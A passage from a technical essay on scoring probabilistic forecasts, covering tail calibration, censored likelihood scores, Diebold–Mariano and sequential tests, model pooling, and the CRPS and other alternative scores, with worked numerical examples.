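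Checking the tail separately is one way round this. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, call a forecaster tail calibrated at a threshold $r$ if two conditions hold:

$$\Pr(Y > r) = \mathbb{E}[1 - P(r)], \qquad \frac{P(Y) - P(r)}{1 - P(r)} \text{ is uniform on } [0,1] \text{ when } Y > r.$$

The first condition concerns how often outcomes exceed the threshold, and the second concerns how far. Suppose the outcomes follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the forecast is Gaussian and the threshold is three standard deviations. Outcomes then exceed the threshold 4.3 times as often as forecast, and 45% of those exceedances have a conditional PIT above 0.9, compared with the 10% expected if the forecast were correct.

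Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of model for UK wind speeds, from simple parametric ones to generative neural networks, and none was tail calibrated. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training objective made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened calibration and performance overall. Checking tail calibration also takes a lot of data. In this example, a 500-day holdout would contain about three outcomes above the threshold, too few to judge tail calibration from a histogram.

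Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, keep a proper score but apply it to different data. They take the $k$ largest observations, divide each by the next largest one, and score the ratios. For distributions whose tails follow a power law, the ratios approximately follow a Pareto distribution, with density $\tfrac1\gamma x^{-1/\gamma-1}$ for $x \ge 1$. The tail index $\gamma$ is larger for heavier tails, and for a Student t it is one divided by the degrees of freedom. With $H$ as the average logarithm of the $k$ ratios, the mean log score of a stated tail index is

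$$-\ln\gamma - \left(\frac1\gamma + 1\right)H,$$

which is highest at $\gamma = H$. This is Hill's estimator, a standard estimate of the tail index.

Stating a tail index of ¼ when the truth is ⅕, the same mistake as choosing four degrees of freedom instead of five, lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.023 nat per scored ratio, compared with 0.003 nat per observation on the full sample. This larger difference doesn't mean more evidence in total, because only $k$ ratios are scored. With 1,000 observations and $k = 50$, the expected total difference is 1.2 nats for the ratios and 2.7 for the full sample. But when only the ratios are scored, the shape of the middle of the distribution no longer affects the comparison.

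The analyst has to choose $k$, and Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend looking for a range of values over which the ranking is stable. Their theory assumes independent observations from one distribution, which rules out a changing variance, but their simulations suggest that changes of scale do little harm. When they ranked five Pareto models of bodily injury claims from US car accidents, one way of grouping the policyholders changed the ranking and another did not.

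### Trimming, clipping and leaving out crises

When the mean score depends on a few days, dropping those days can reward forecasters who understate the variance. Suppose the outcomes are standard Gaussian and the analyst discards each forecaster's worst 5% of scores. These come from the largest errors, so the remaining squared errors average 0.76, and a forecaster who states a variance of 0.76 gets a better trimmed mean than one who states the true variance of 1. When the outcomes follow the t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, trimming just 1% makes 0.83 the best variance for a Gaussian forecast. Dropping the same dates for every forecaster creates the same problem if the analyst picks the dates by the size of the errors.

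Clipping replaces every score below some floor with the floor. Suppose the floor is −5 and outcomes follow a standard Gaussian. A forecaster who states that distribution scores −5 on the 0.43% of days when the outcome is more than 2.86 standard deviations from the mean. The forecaster can do better by giving those outcomes zero density and spreading their probability over the rest of the distribution in proportion. The score on the extreme days stays at −5, and the score on every other day rises by 0.004 nat. Clipping therefore rewards forecasters for giving zero density to outcomes that can occur, a mistake that the unclipped score penalises without limit.

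Leaving out a crisis can reverse the ranking of two models. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) compares forecasts of US output from a model in which changes in volatility and skewness affect the economy with forecasts from a version that omits those effects. From 1975 to 2023, the full model's total log-likelihood was 1,085 nats higher. The pandemic quarters, from early 2020 to mid-2021, added 1,108 nats to its lead, so without them it would have trailed by 23. The full model trailed a third model, without skewness, by 4,577 nats, of which 4,530 came from the pandemic quarters.

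These totals average over horizons of one to eight quarters and use a log score weighted towards the tails, which magnifies extremes. Even so, a total determined by six quarters mainly reflects performance during the pandemic. An analyst can reasonably report scores with and without such a period. An analyst who reports only the calm years is answering a narrower question, and should decide to do so before anyone has seen the scores.

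Changing the forecast is safer than changing the score. A forecaster can give a much wider distribution a small weight $\varepsilon$ in every forecast, which by the inequality above lowers the score by at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ a day. Mixing 1% of a Gaussian with standard deviation 5 into a standard Gaussian lowers the score by at most 0.010 nat on any day, and raises it from −13.4 to −7.6 when the outcome is five of the original standard deviations from the mean. The score remains proper, and the forecast explicitly includes the possibility of unexpected events.

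### Scoring one region of the distribution

Sometimes only part of the distribution matters. The Amsterdam School of Economics, in *Study by ASE researchers accepted in leading journal* (2026), gives the example of someone who wants to sit on a terrace and cares only about temperatures above 18 degrees. Similarly, a bank's risk managers care about large losses.

Wu and Griffin point out that multiplying the log score by a weight, for example 1 when the outcome is at or below a threshold $r$ and 0 otherwise, makes it improper. A forecaster can raise the weighted score by moving probability into the region that counts, whether or not it belongs there. If the true probability of the region is 5%, a forecaster who puts all the probability there can state 20 times the true density and gain 0.05 × ln 20 = 0.15 nat a day on average.

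Diks and colleagues propose two replacements. The conditional likelihood score uses the forecast's distribution within the region, rescaled to total probability 1:

$$S_{\text{cond}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \le r\}\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{P(r)}.$$

The censored likelihood score also counts the days on which the outcome falls outside the region:

$$S_{\text{cens}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \le r\}\,\ln p(y) + \mathbf{1}\{y > r\}\,\ln\left[1 - P(r)\right].$$

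It is the ordinary log score for someone who sees the exact outcome if it is at or below $r$ and otherwise learns only that it was higher. A forecaster who exaggerates the tail therefore loses a little on every ordinary day, through the second term. For a region with soft edges, a weight $w(y)$ between 0 and 1 replaces the indicator, and the censored score becomes

$$w(y)\ln p(y) + \left[1 - w(y)\right]\ln\left[1 - \int p(x)\,w(x)\,dx\right].$$

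de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give an example that separates the three scores. The outcome lies between 0 and 3, and each forecast spreads probability evenly within each unit interval. The true probabilities of the three intervals are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Forecast F states 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and forecast G states 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Only the middle interval matters, and F is exactly right there. The expected scores are:

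| Score | F | G | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | −0.367 | −0.204 | G, wrongly |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Censored | −0.673 | −0.754 | F |

The two forecasts tie on the conditional score because both are flat within the middle interval, and rescaling removes the difference in the total probability they assign to it. The conditional score can compare the shapes of two tails but not how often outcomes reach them, which anyone setting aside money for losses needs to know.

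Diks and colleagues compared GARCH models with Student t and Laplace errors on 5,115 daily forecasts of S&P 500 returns. They scored only the left tail, with thresholds at the 5% and 1% quantiles of past returns. The table gives the Student t model's average lead over the Laplace model in nats per day.

| Score | Worst 5% of returns | Worst 1% of returns |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
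| Conditional | +0.0016 | +0.0008 |
| Censored | +0.0016 | +0.0012 |

The weighted score favours the Laplace model, and the two proper scores favour the Student t, though its lead on the censored score is not statistically significant. A separate check of the models' quantiles also favours the Student t. Returns fell below its 5% and 1% quantiles on 5.3% and 1.0% of days, and below the Laplace model's on 4.1% and 0.6%. The Laplace model overstated the risk of large losses, which raised its weighted score.

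The censored score can still mislead in small samples. In simulations with 500 outcomes from a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a threshold far out in the tail, a test based on this score favoured the Gaussian more often than chance would explain. When few or no outcomes fall beyond the threshold, the Gaussian scores slightly higher on all the others because it gives the tail less probability. The problem was much smaller with 2,000 outcomes.

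De Punder and colleagues (2026) extend censoring to any strictly proper score. Their method keeps the forecast unchanged inside the region of interest, moves all remaining probability to a single point, and applies the chosen score to the result. With the log score, this gives the censored likelihood score. With scores that depend on distance, such as the CRPS, the analyst must also choose where to put the point. They prove that, for distinguishing two fully specified tails, a test based on the censored likelihood is the most powerful available, and one based on the conditional likelihood is not. In their applications to finance, inflation and climate, censoring generally separated good models from poor ones better than other methods did.

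### Is the severity a fault?

Some forecasters regard the log score's treatment of surprises as a defect. LessWrong's page *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers* notes that forecasters may be tempted towards caution because the score penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Wu and Griffin use the CRPS as a more robust check because it is less sensitive to the tails. A data error can also decide a comparison. A typing mistake that turns 1.5 into 15 lowers the log-likelihood under a standard Gaussian by 111 nats, which lowers the mean over 500 days by 0.22. The density five standard deviations out is usually an unexamined extrapolation from a convenient formula. A density estimated from simulated parameter draws is also least accurate that far out.

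The opposing view is that a forecaster who states a distribution has also made a claim about its tails. Under a standard Gaussian, a move of five standard deviations in either direction happens about once in 1.7 million days, or roughly 6,900 years of trading. Under the t with five degrees of freedom, it happens about once in three years. One such move in a 500-day holdout is strong evidence against the Gaussian, with a density ratio of $e^{6}$, about 400, in favor of the t. In Dawid and Vovk's betting game, a gambler who bet on the t against the Gaussian would have multiplied their capital by about 400 that day.

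The caution that worries the first group is mostly harmless, since a forecaster who is unsure of the variance should lean towards a wider distribution anyway. The complaints about bad data and unexamined tails are stronger, but the forecaster can deal with both by checking the outlier against its source and stating a tail that allows for surprises. If nobody will use the tail probabilities, a score that depends so heavily on them measures something the user doesn't need, which is a reason to choose a different score from the start.

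## Comparing models and allowing for chance

A higher mean log score on one holdout may be luck. To judge how likely that is, an analyst needs both models' scores date by date:

1. Score both models on the same observations, in the same units.
2. For each date, take the difference $d_t = \ln p_t(y_t) - \ln r_t(y_t)$.
3. Average the differences to get $\bar d$, the gap between the two mean log scores.
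4. Compute the standard error of $\bar d$ from the differences themselves.

Suppose the differences in log-likelihood between two models over 1,700 observations have a mean of 0.015 nat and a standard deviation of 0.2. If the differences are independent, the standard error of the mean is $0.2/\sqrt{1700}$, or about 0.005. The mean is then 3.1 standard errors above zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0055 to 0.0245.

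Successive differences are often correlated, because a model that copes better with turbulence collects its gains in clusters. The usual correction, due to Newey and West, adds the covariances $\hat\gamma_j$ between differences $j$ observations apart to their variance $\hat\gamma_0$:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac1n\left[\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{j}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j\right]}.$$

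A common rule sets $L$ to $4(n/100)^{2/9}$, rounded down, which gives 7 here. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.2 and the correlation fades geometrically with lag, the standard error rises to 0.0058 and the lead falls to 2.6 standard errors.

### Why separate intervals waste the pairing

Some analysts instead compute a confidence interval for each model's mean score and check whether the intervals overlap. Deshpande and colleagues call one model better only if the lower end of its interval lies above the upper end of the other's. This method doesn't account for both models scoring worse on the same days.

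With a correct Gaussian forecast, daily log scores have a standard deviation of 0.71. Over 1,700 days, each model's interval is its mean plus or minus 0.034 nat, so the intervals separate only if the gap between the means exceeds 0.069. In the example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.96, so their paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and a gap of 0.010 is already two standard errors. Establishing a lead of 0.015 nat would take about 700 observations with paired differences and about 35,600 with separate intervals. Deshpande and colleagues lost little by using separate intervals because they deliberately used large test sets.

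### Formal tests

The Diebold–Mariano test (1995) formalises the paired comparison, with the null hypothesis that the expected difference is zero. The statistic is $\bar d$ divided by its standard error, and the test rejects the null at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) prefers this two-sided version because it needs no benchmark model. The paper also counts how often the test rejects in favour of the worse model.

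Diebold and Mariano worked with the errors of point forecasts. *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles* (2014) describes how Amisano and Giacomini (2007) applied the same idea to densities. They multiply each $d_t$ by a weight and test whether the weighted average has expectation zero by comparing the test statistic with a standard normal distribution. With equal weights, this is a test of the mean log score. Weights that emphasise one region of outcomes make the comparison improper, in the same way as the weighted score in the previous section.

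*Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) explains that the normal approximation requires the differences to have stable statistical behaviour over time and the dependence between differences far apart in time to fade fast enough. The differences must also have a finite moment of some order above two, which is slightly stronger than finite variance. Giacomini and White (2006) relaxed the stability requirement. According to *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012), their version allows nonstationary data if the forecasts come from models with a finite memory, such as those estimated on a rolling window. Their hypothesis concerns the forecasts as issued, including errors from estimating parameters, so a true model with many parameters can lose to a simpler false one.

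### Heavy-tailed differences

The finite-variance requirement can fail when one forecast has thin tails. For large errors, the Student t's log-likelihood exceeds the Gaussian's by an amount that grows with the square of the error, so the difference has finite variance only if the errors have a finite fourth moment. Frederiksen and colleagues cite evidence that stock returns have power-law tails with index 3, which would make their moments above the third infinite. If a Gaussian forecast's standardised errors had such tails, the differences would have a tail index of 1.5 and infinite variance. Between two Student t forecasts, the difference grows only with the logarithm of the error, so its variance would be finite even with these tails.

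Frederiksen and colleagues simulated tests of a true null hypothesis at the 5% level. When extremes were equally likely in both directions, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected the null 3% to 8% of the time. When nine in ten extremes were in the same direction, it rejected 18% of the time with a tail index of 1.5 and 71% with an index of 1.1. Even samples of 100,000 observations barely reduced the excess rejections. Comparing a Gaussian with a Student t resembles the skewed case, because every extreme favours the t.

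They recommend subsampling with runs of $1.5\sqrt n$ consecutive observations. The analyst computes $\sum d_t/\sqrt{\sum d_t^2}$ for the whole holdout and for every run of that length. With 1,700 observations, that gives 1,640 runs of 61. The test rejects if the full-sample value lies outside the central 95% of the values from the runs. For an index of 1.5, this reduced the false rejection rate to 8% with 1,000 observations and 5% with 100,000. For an index of 1.1, the test still rejected far too often.

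Using subsampling instead of the standard test can change the conclusions. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the won–dollar exchange rate over 6,333 days, scoring them by quantile loss rather than log score. Under the standard test, one GARCH-based method beat all nine others. Under subsampling, they found no significant evidence that simple rolling-window forecasts were worse than any of the more sophisticated ones.

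A second failure occurs when the holdout contains no extreme outcomes. Suppose forecasts A and B are identical, except that B moves 0.1% of its probability into a region of extreme outcomes to which A gives none. A then scores 0.001 nat higher than B on every ordinary day, and because this difference never varies, the test statistic is infinite. If the region's true probability is 0.1%, B is exactly right, yet 37% of 1,000-day holdouts contain no extreme outcome, and in all of them the test favours A with a p-value of zero. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a similar result for interval forecasts, where the narrower interval scores better until an outcome misses it. When the expected number of misses is small, every valid test has almost no power, and the additional rejections by the Diebold–Mariano test are errors.

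Even with enough data, the log score may not give the most powerful test. *Forecaster's Dilemma* reports a simulation with heavy-tailed outcomes in which Diebold–Mariano tests based on the CRPS identified the better forecast more often than tests based on the log score.

### Checking more than once

An ordinary significance test is valid when the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and tests once. If two forecasters are equally good and the analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the holdout data, the chance of at least one false rejection is 19%. That chance approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

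The gambler's capital from the first section offers one remedy. If $r$ is the true density at every step, the expected value of the capital $\prod_t p_t(y_t)/r_t(y_t)$ never exceeds its starting value of 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. If the cumulative log-likelihood of $p$ ever leads that of $r$ by $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, this is therefore evidence against $r$ at the 5% level, however often the analyst looks. But it is only evidence that $r$ is not exactly right, and few people would believe that $r$ was exactly right to begin with.

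Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the more useful hypothesis that one forecaster is no better than the other on average so far. They construct a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for each date such that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true average difference up to its date. They also measure accumulated evidence with the same betting logic as the gambler's capital. Neither method requires assumptions about how the outcomes arise. An earlier method tested the hypothesis that one forecaster is not better on *any* date. Choe and Ramdas object that, under that test, a forecaster that is generally worse but slightly better every Sunday would count as an improvement.

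This makes the interval wider. For differences with roughly Gaussian variation of known size, one of their formulas gives a half-width of at least 3.04 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. In the running example, with independent differences, the interval at the end of the holdout would be 0.0003 to 0.0297, which still just excludes zero.

Choe and Ramdas applied a confidence sequence to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Las Vegas betting odds predicted the winners better on average than the website FiveThirtyEight, and the difference was clear after about 10,000 games. They used the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability, which is bounded. Their main theorems need bounded score differences, so they don't apply directly to the log score, which is unbounded. They suggest truncating the log score, which keeps the inference valid but makes the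 score improper. The alternative is an approximate confidence sequence that is reliable only in large samples.

### Plotting the cumulative difference

The running total $C_k = d_1 + \dots + d_k$, plotted against the date, shows when one model gained on the other. Its slope over any stretch is the average lead in that period. A flat line means the models did equally well, and a vertical step means their scores differed greatly on a single day.

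A steady gain and a gain made in a few days can have the same average. Suppose model A leads a benchmark by an average of 0.01 nat a day over 1,000 days, with a daily standard deviation of 0.1. Its cumulative lead grows fairly evenly to 10 nats, and its average lead is 3.2 standard errors above zero. Model B loses 0.01 nat on each of 995 days and gains 4 nats on each of the other five. Its cumulative lead falls slowly between five jumps and also ends at about 10 nats, but its average lead is only 1.1 standard errors above zero. B is better than the benchmark only if the 4-nat gains occur on more than about one day in 400. They occurred on one day in 200 in the holdout, but five events give only a rough estimate of that frequency.

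To put a number on this check, the analyst can sort the differences by size and report how much of the final total came from the largest five or ten. Dropping those days and recomputing the mean would be a mistake, for the reasons given under trimming.

The cumulative difference in log-likelihood between two equally good models normally wanders somewhat. In the running example, the total of 1,700 independent differences has a standard deviation of 8.2 nats, so two such models could easily end 8 nats apart, and one could seem to be pulling ahead for long stretches.

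### Bayes factors

The cumulative difference also has a Bayesian reading. Durham and Geweke (2014), in *Improving Asset Price Prediction When All Models are False*, write the relation as

$$\ln\frac{\text{posterior probability of } p}{\text{posterior probability of } r} = \ln\frac{\text{prior probability of } p}{\text{prior probability of } r} + C_n.$$

The data multiply the odds by $e^{C_n}$, the Bayes factor. The relation is exact when each model's log scores add up to its log marginal likelihood (see the section on the holdout). If scoring starts after a training period, the odds at the end of that period replace the prior odds. For plug-in forecasts, Durham and Geweke treat $C_n$ as indicating the order of magnitude.

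In the running example $C_n$ is 25.5, so the Bayes factor is about 120 billion, but the Diebold–Mariano statistic was only 3.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.002. The two results differ so much because the Bayes factor compares only two possibilities, that $p$ is true and that $r$ is true. When two forecasts are close and one of them is true, the expected difference is about half the variance of the differences in size, which here gives +0.02 if $p$ is true and −0.02 if $r$ is. The observed mean of 0.015 is one standard error from the first value and seven from the second. The Diebold–Mariano test uses a value between these two, zero, which would mean that both models are wrong by the same amount.

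A Bayes factor can be enormous when the practical gain is small. Durham and Geweke compared two stochastic volatility models on 4,596 daily stock returns. The odds in favour of the better model were on the order of a billion to one, yet that model gave each day's return only 0.5% more density on average.

### Many candidates

Comparing many models with one benchmark creates false discoveries. Bao and colleagues compared 79 alternatives with Gaussian GARCH. If every alternative were only as good as the benchmark, about four would still pass a 5% test. If the comparisons were independent, the best of the 79 would need a lead of 3.2 standard errors to be significant, so the lead of 3.1 in the running example would fall just short.

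White's reality check (2000), which Bao and colleagues used to reject the benchmark, tests the hypothesis that no alternative has a better expected score than the benchmark. The statistic is the largest average lead over the benchmark among the alternatives. To estimate how large this lead would be by chance, the analyst resamples blocks of consecutive dates, keeping all the models' score differences for a date together, and subtracts each model's average lead in the original data. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the largest lead when all models are equally good. Because the resampling preserves the correlation between similar models, adding ten variants of one idea increases the largest lead expected by chance less than adding ten separate ideas would.

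The reality check loses power when the list includes very poor models, because it treats them as being as good as the benchmark. Hansen's refinement (2005) divides each model's lead over the benchmark by its standard error and leaves clearly inferior models out of the reference distribution. Both tests assume finite variances, but Frederiksen and colleagues extend Hansen's approach to heavy tails. When there is no natural benchmark, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* uses the model confidence set of Hansen and colleagues (2011), which repeatedly removes the worst model until a test can no longer distinguish the rest.

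None of these tests removes the upward bias in the winner's score (see the section on the holdout). Reusing the holdout for another round of models adds to the bias, and the tests can account only for candidates the analyst reports. Comparing the winner with the benchmark once, on a final, untouched stretch of data, avoids the problem, but a short stretch provides only weak evidence. With differences like those in the running example, a real gain of 0.015 nat would be significant in a one-sided 5% test only 44% of the time over 400 days. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,100 days.

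### Pooling models

Instead of choosing one model, a forecaster can average the predictive densities. A linear pool of two models states

$$w\,p_t(y) + (1-w)\,r_t(y), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

On each day the logarithm of this average is at least as high as the average of the two log scores, because the logarithm is concave. The total score is also concave in $w$, as its second derivative shows:

$$-\sum_t\left[\frac{p_t(y_t)-r_t(y_t)}{w\,p_t(y_t)+(1-w)\,r_t(y_t)}\right]^2 \le 0.$$

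The average score therefore has a single peak as the weight varies, which software finds easily, and the best weight may be one that mixes the two models. In the three days of temperature forecasts, a pool with a quarter of its weight on the narrow forecast averages −1.908, better than the narrow forecast alone (−2.169) or the wide one alone (−1.925). The pool scores better than the wide forecast on the two ordinary days and keeps most of the wide forecast's advantage over the narrow one on the third.

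The highest-scoring pool of models can exclude the best single model. Geweke and Amisano give an example with two observations. Model 1 assigns density 0.4 to both, model 2 assigns 0.1 and 1.0, and model 3 assigns 1.0 and 0.1. Model 1 has the highest total log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. An equal pool of models 2 and 3 assigns 0.55 to both observations and scores −1.20, and giving model 1 any weight would lower that score.

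The same thing happened with their 7,324 forecasts of S&P 500 returns, on which t-GARCH was the best single model.

| Forecast | Weights | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH alone | | −9,317.50 |
| EGARCH and Markov mixture | 0.47, 0.53 | −9,280.34 |
| The same two, weights updated daily | Varying | −9,282.68 |
| EGARCH, t-GARCH and Markov mixture | 0.32, 0.42, 0.26 | −9,264.83 |
| The same three, equal weights | ⅓ each | −9,265.62 |

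The pool of EGARCH and the Markov mixture beat t-GARCH by 37 nats, although EGARCH alone trailed t-GARCH by 232. Geweke and Amisano chose the weights in the second row with hindsight, but weights based on past data alone scored only 2 nats less. In the three-model pool, a model's weight is not a measure of its usefulness. Removing the Markov mixture, which has the smallest weight, lowers the score by 31 nats, while removing t-GARCH, which has the largest, lowers it by 16.

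These results imply that none of the candidates is true. If $p$ were the true density, the ratio $r_t(y_t)/p_t(y_t)$ would average 1 in a long sample, so moving a little weight from $p$ to $r$ would bring no gain, and by concavity neither would moving more. Choosing one weight after seeing the data might add a fraction of a nat, but pooling t-GARCH with the Markov mixture added 33 nats. Geweke and Amisano also show that a mixture model whose parameters are estimated jointly can, in large samples, do at least as well as the pool. Some model outside the list could therefore improve on the candidates by at least the pool's lead. Bayes factors don't reveal that all the candidates are false. They give odds of about $e^{19}$ for t-GARCH over its nearest rival, so Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their posterior probabilities, would rely on t-GARCH almost entirely.

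Durham and Geweke compared these approaches on 42 models of later S&P 500 returns, from 1992 to 2010. A pool with equal weights beat the best single model by 24 nats, and a pool with optimal weights, updated daily, beat it by 31. The optimal pool gave no weight to the best single model and some to the worst. Using the model with the best record so far each day scored nearly 40 nats below the equal-weight pool. Bayesian model averaging scored 27 below it, and the group of models to which it gave nearly all the probability changed over the years. An analyst who plotted these cumulative differences would have seen reason to avoid both methods.

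Optimal weights scored only 7 nats higher than equal weights in that study, and less than 1 nat higher in the three-model pool above. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, note that equal weights often beat more sophisticated weighting. The score is so flat near its peak that errors in estimated weights can lower it more than the optimal weights would raise it. They put a prior distribution on the weights, which can pull them towards equality. This method outperformed both equal weights and model averaging in their simulations and in forecasts of US flu hospitalisations in 2023–24.

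## When another score fits better

Every proper score favours the true distribution on average, but real forecasts are all somewhat wrong. Wessel and colleagues note that the ranking of imperfect forecasts generally depends on the score. Common alternatives to the log score are the CRPS, the interval score and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, and lower is better for all three.

### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score compares the whole forecast distribution function $P$ with the outcome $y$:

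$$\mathrm{CRPS}(P,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(P(x) - \mathbf 1\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx = \mathbb E|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral adds up the Brier scores of the forecast's yes-or-no statements, "the outcome will be at most $x$", over all thresholds $x$. The CRPS has the same unit as the data, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

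Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for near misses. On the third day of the temperature example, the narrow forecast and the very vague one tied on the log score, but their CRPS values are 1.94 and 8.11 degrees. The CRPS also stays finite when a forecast rules out what happened. For example, the uniform forecast between 10 and 20 degrees gets a CRPS of 3.43 degrees if the temperature is 20.1.

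But the CRPS barely penalizes errors in small probabilities, because it squares the errors. Suppose a threshold has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, and one forecaster states 0.2% while another states one in a million. Each error adds about 0.000001 to the expected Brier score at that threshold. If the exceedance is scored as a yes-or-no event, the first error worsens the expected log score by 0.0003 nat and the second by 0.0059, about 19 times as much.

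### The interval score

Gneiting and Raftery proposed the interval score for forecasters who state only an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac2\alpha\,(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\} + \frac2\alpha\,(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}.$$

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty proportional to how far the outcome falls outside it. On the third day, the narrow forecast's 90% interval ran from 11.4 to 14.6 degrees and the outcome was 15.5, so the score was 3.3 for width plus 17.1 for the miss. The wide forecast's interval contained the outcome, so its score was its width, 6.6. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes the link to the CRPS, which evaluates the forecast's quantiles at every level, whereas the interval score uses only two. The interval score therefore doesn't depend on how the forecaster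 spread probability inside the interval or beyond it.

### The Dawid–Sebastiani score

This score uses only the forecast's mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \ln s^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{s^2}.$$

A Gaussian with the forecast's mean and variance has log score $-\tfrac12(\ln 2\pi + \mathrm{DS})$, where DS is the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Ranking forecasters by DS is therefore the same as replacing each forecast with that Gaussian and ranking by log score. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, suggest DS as a substitute for the log score when the forecast has no density.

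The Dawid–Sebastiani (DS) score treats each forecast as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. This makes little difference if the forecasts are nearly Gaussian. Otherwise it ignores their shape, including how much probability they give to extreme outcomes. For example, if the outcome is ten standard deviations from the mean, a Student t forecast with five degrees of freedom has a log-likelihood about 40 nats higher than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, but DS scores the two equally.

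### Two forecasters, two rankings

Suppose outcomes are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A cautious forecaster is slightly biased and too wide, stating a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.3. A confident forecaster has the centre exactly right but states a standard deviation of 0.7, which makes the tails far too thin. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, give the formula for the expected CRPS of one Gaussian when another is true. The expected scores are:

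| Forecaster | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS | 50% interval score | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | −1.419 | 0.564 | 2.54 | 4.13 |
| Cautious | −1.504 | 0.597 | 2.69 | 4.58 |
| Confident | −1.583 | 0.579 | 2.60 | 4.78 |

The cautious forecaster does better on the log score and the 90% interval score, while the confident one does better on the CRPS and the 50% interval score. Under the log score, the confident forecaster leads by 0.65 nat when the outcome is exactly 0, and the cautious one leads by 4.33 nats when it is 2.5, so one outcome of 2.5 cancels almost seven outcomes at the centre. Under the CRPS, the leads are 0.17 and 0.59, so one outcome of 2.5 cancels only about three and a half.

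Each ranking suits a different use of the forecasts. Someone who loses money in proportion to the distance between forecast and outcome has reason to prefer the confident forecaster. That preference makes less sense for someone insuring against outcomes beyond 2.5, because the confident forecaster gives those outcomes a probability of 0.04% when the true probability is 1.2%.

### Scale

Multiplying the data and the forecasts by 10 makes the CRPS gaps between forecasters 10 times larger, because every CRPS is multiplied by 10, while the gaps in log score stay the same. This difference matters whenever an average covers observations with different spreads.

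Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.1 on half the days, which are calm, and 1 on the other half, which are volatile. Model A's standard deviation is twice the true value on calm days and correct on volatile ones. Model B's is correct on calm days and 50% too high on volatile ones. B has the better log score, with an average shortfall from a correct forecast of 0.064 nat against A's 0.159. A does better on CRPS, with a shortfall of 0.0046 against B's 0.0140. A's error is larger relative to the true standard deviation, but it occurs on calm days, when the outcomes and the forecast errors are small in absolute terms.

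Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in the forecast's centre or width, proportional to the true spread, costs the same whatever that spread is. For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, let the stated centre be off by a small fraction $a$ of $\sigma$ and the stated standard deviation by a small fraction $b$. The approximate costs are

$$\text{log score: } \tfrac12 a^2 + b^2, \qquad \text{CRPS: } \sigma\left(0.28\,a^2 + 0.14\,b^2\right).$$

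The log score is locally scale invariant, unlike the CRPS. Absolute error also grows with $\sigma$, and squared error grows with $\sigma^2$.

This dependence can make a comparison noisy. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 observations whose volatility changed over time, and compared the true model with versions that misstated the noise level. The true model scored better than those versions considerably more often under the log score than under the CRPS. In their data on pedestrians in 227 Stockholm streets, removing about 20 of the busiest streets halved the average CRPS.

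They propose a scaled version, the SCRPS, which is strictly proper and locally scale invariant. In the orientation where higher is better, it is

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(P,y) = -\frac{\mathbb E|X-y|}{\mathbb E|X-X'|} - \tfrac12\ln \mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

In the volatility simulation it did almost as well as the log score, and it needs only simulated values. It can't score a point forecast, though, because its denominator would be zero. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) analyses a compromise whose penalties grow with the square root of the scale.

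Whether scale should affect the score depends on the subject. Bolin and Wallin give the example of a disease in counties of different sizes, where a locally scale invariant score would give a case in a small county more weight than one in a large county. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) gives an example where scale shouldn't affect the score, extreme rainfall over a region. Infrastructure in each place has adapted to local conditions, so accuracy matters equally everywhere.

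### Outliers

For large errors under a Gaussian forecast, the CRPS grows linearly with the error, while the log score's penalty grows with its square. Under a Laplace forecast, both grow linearly, without limit.

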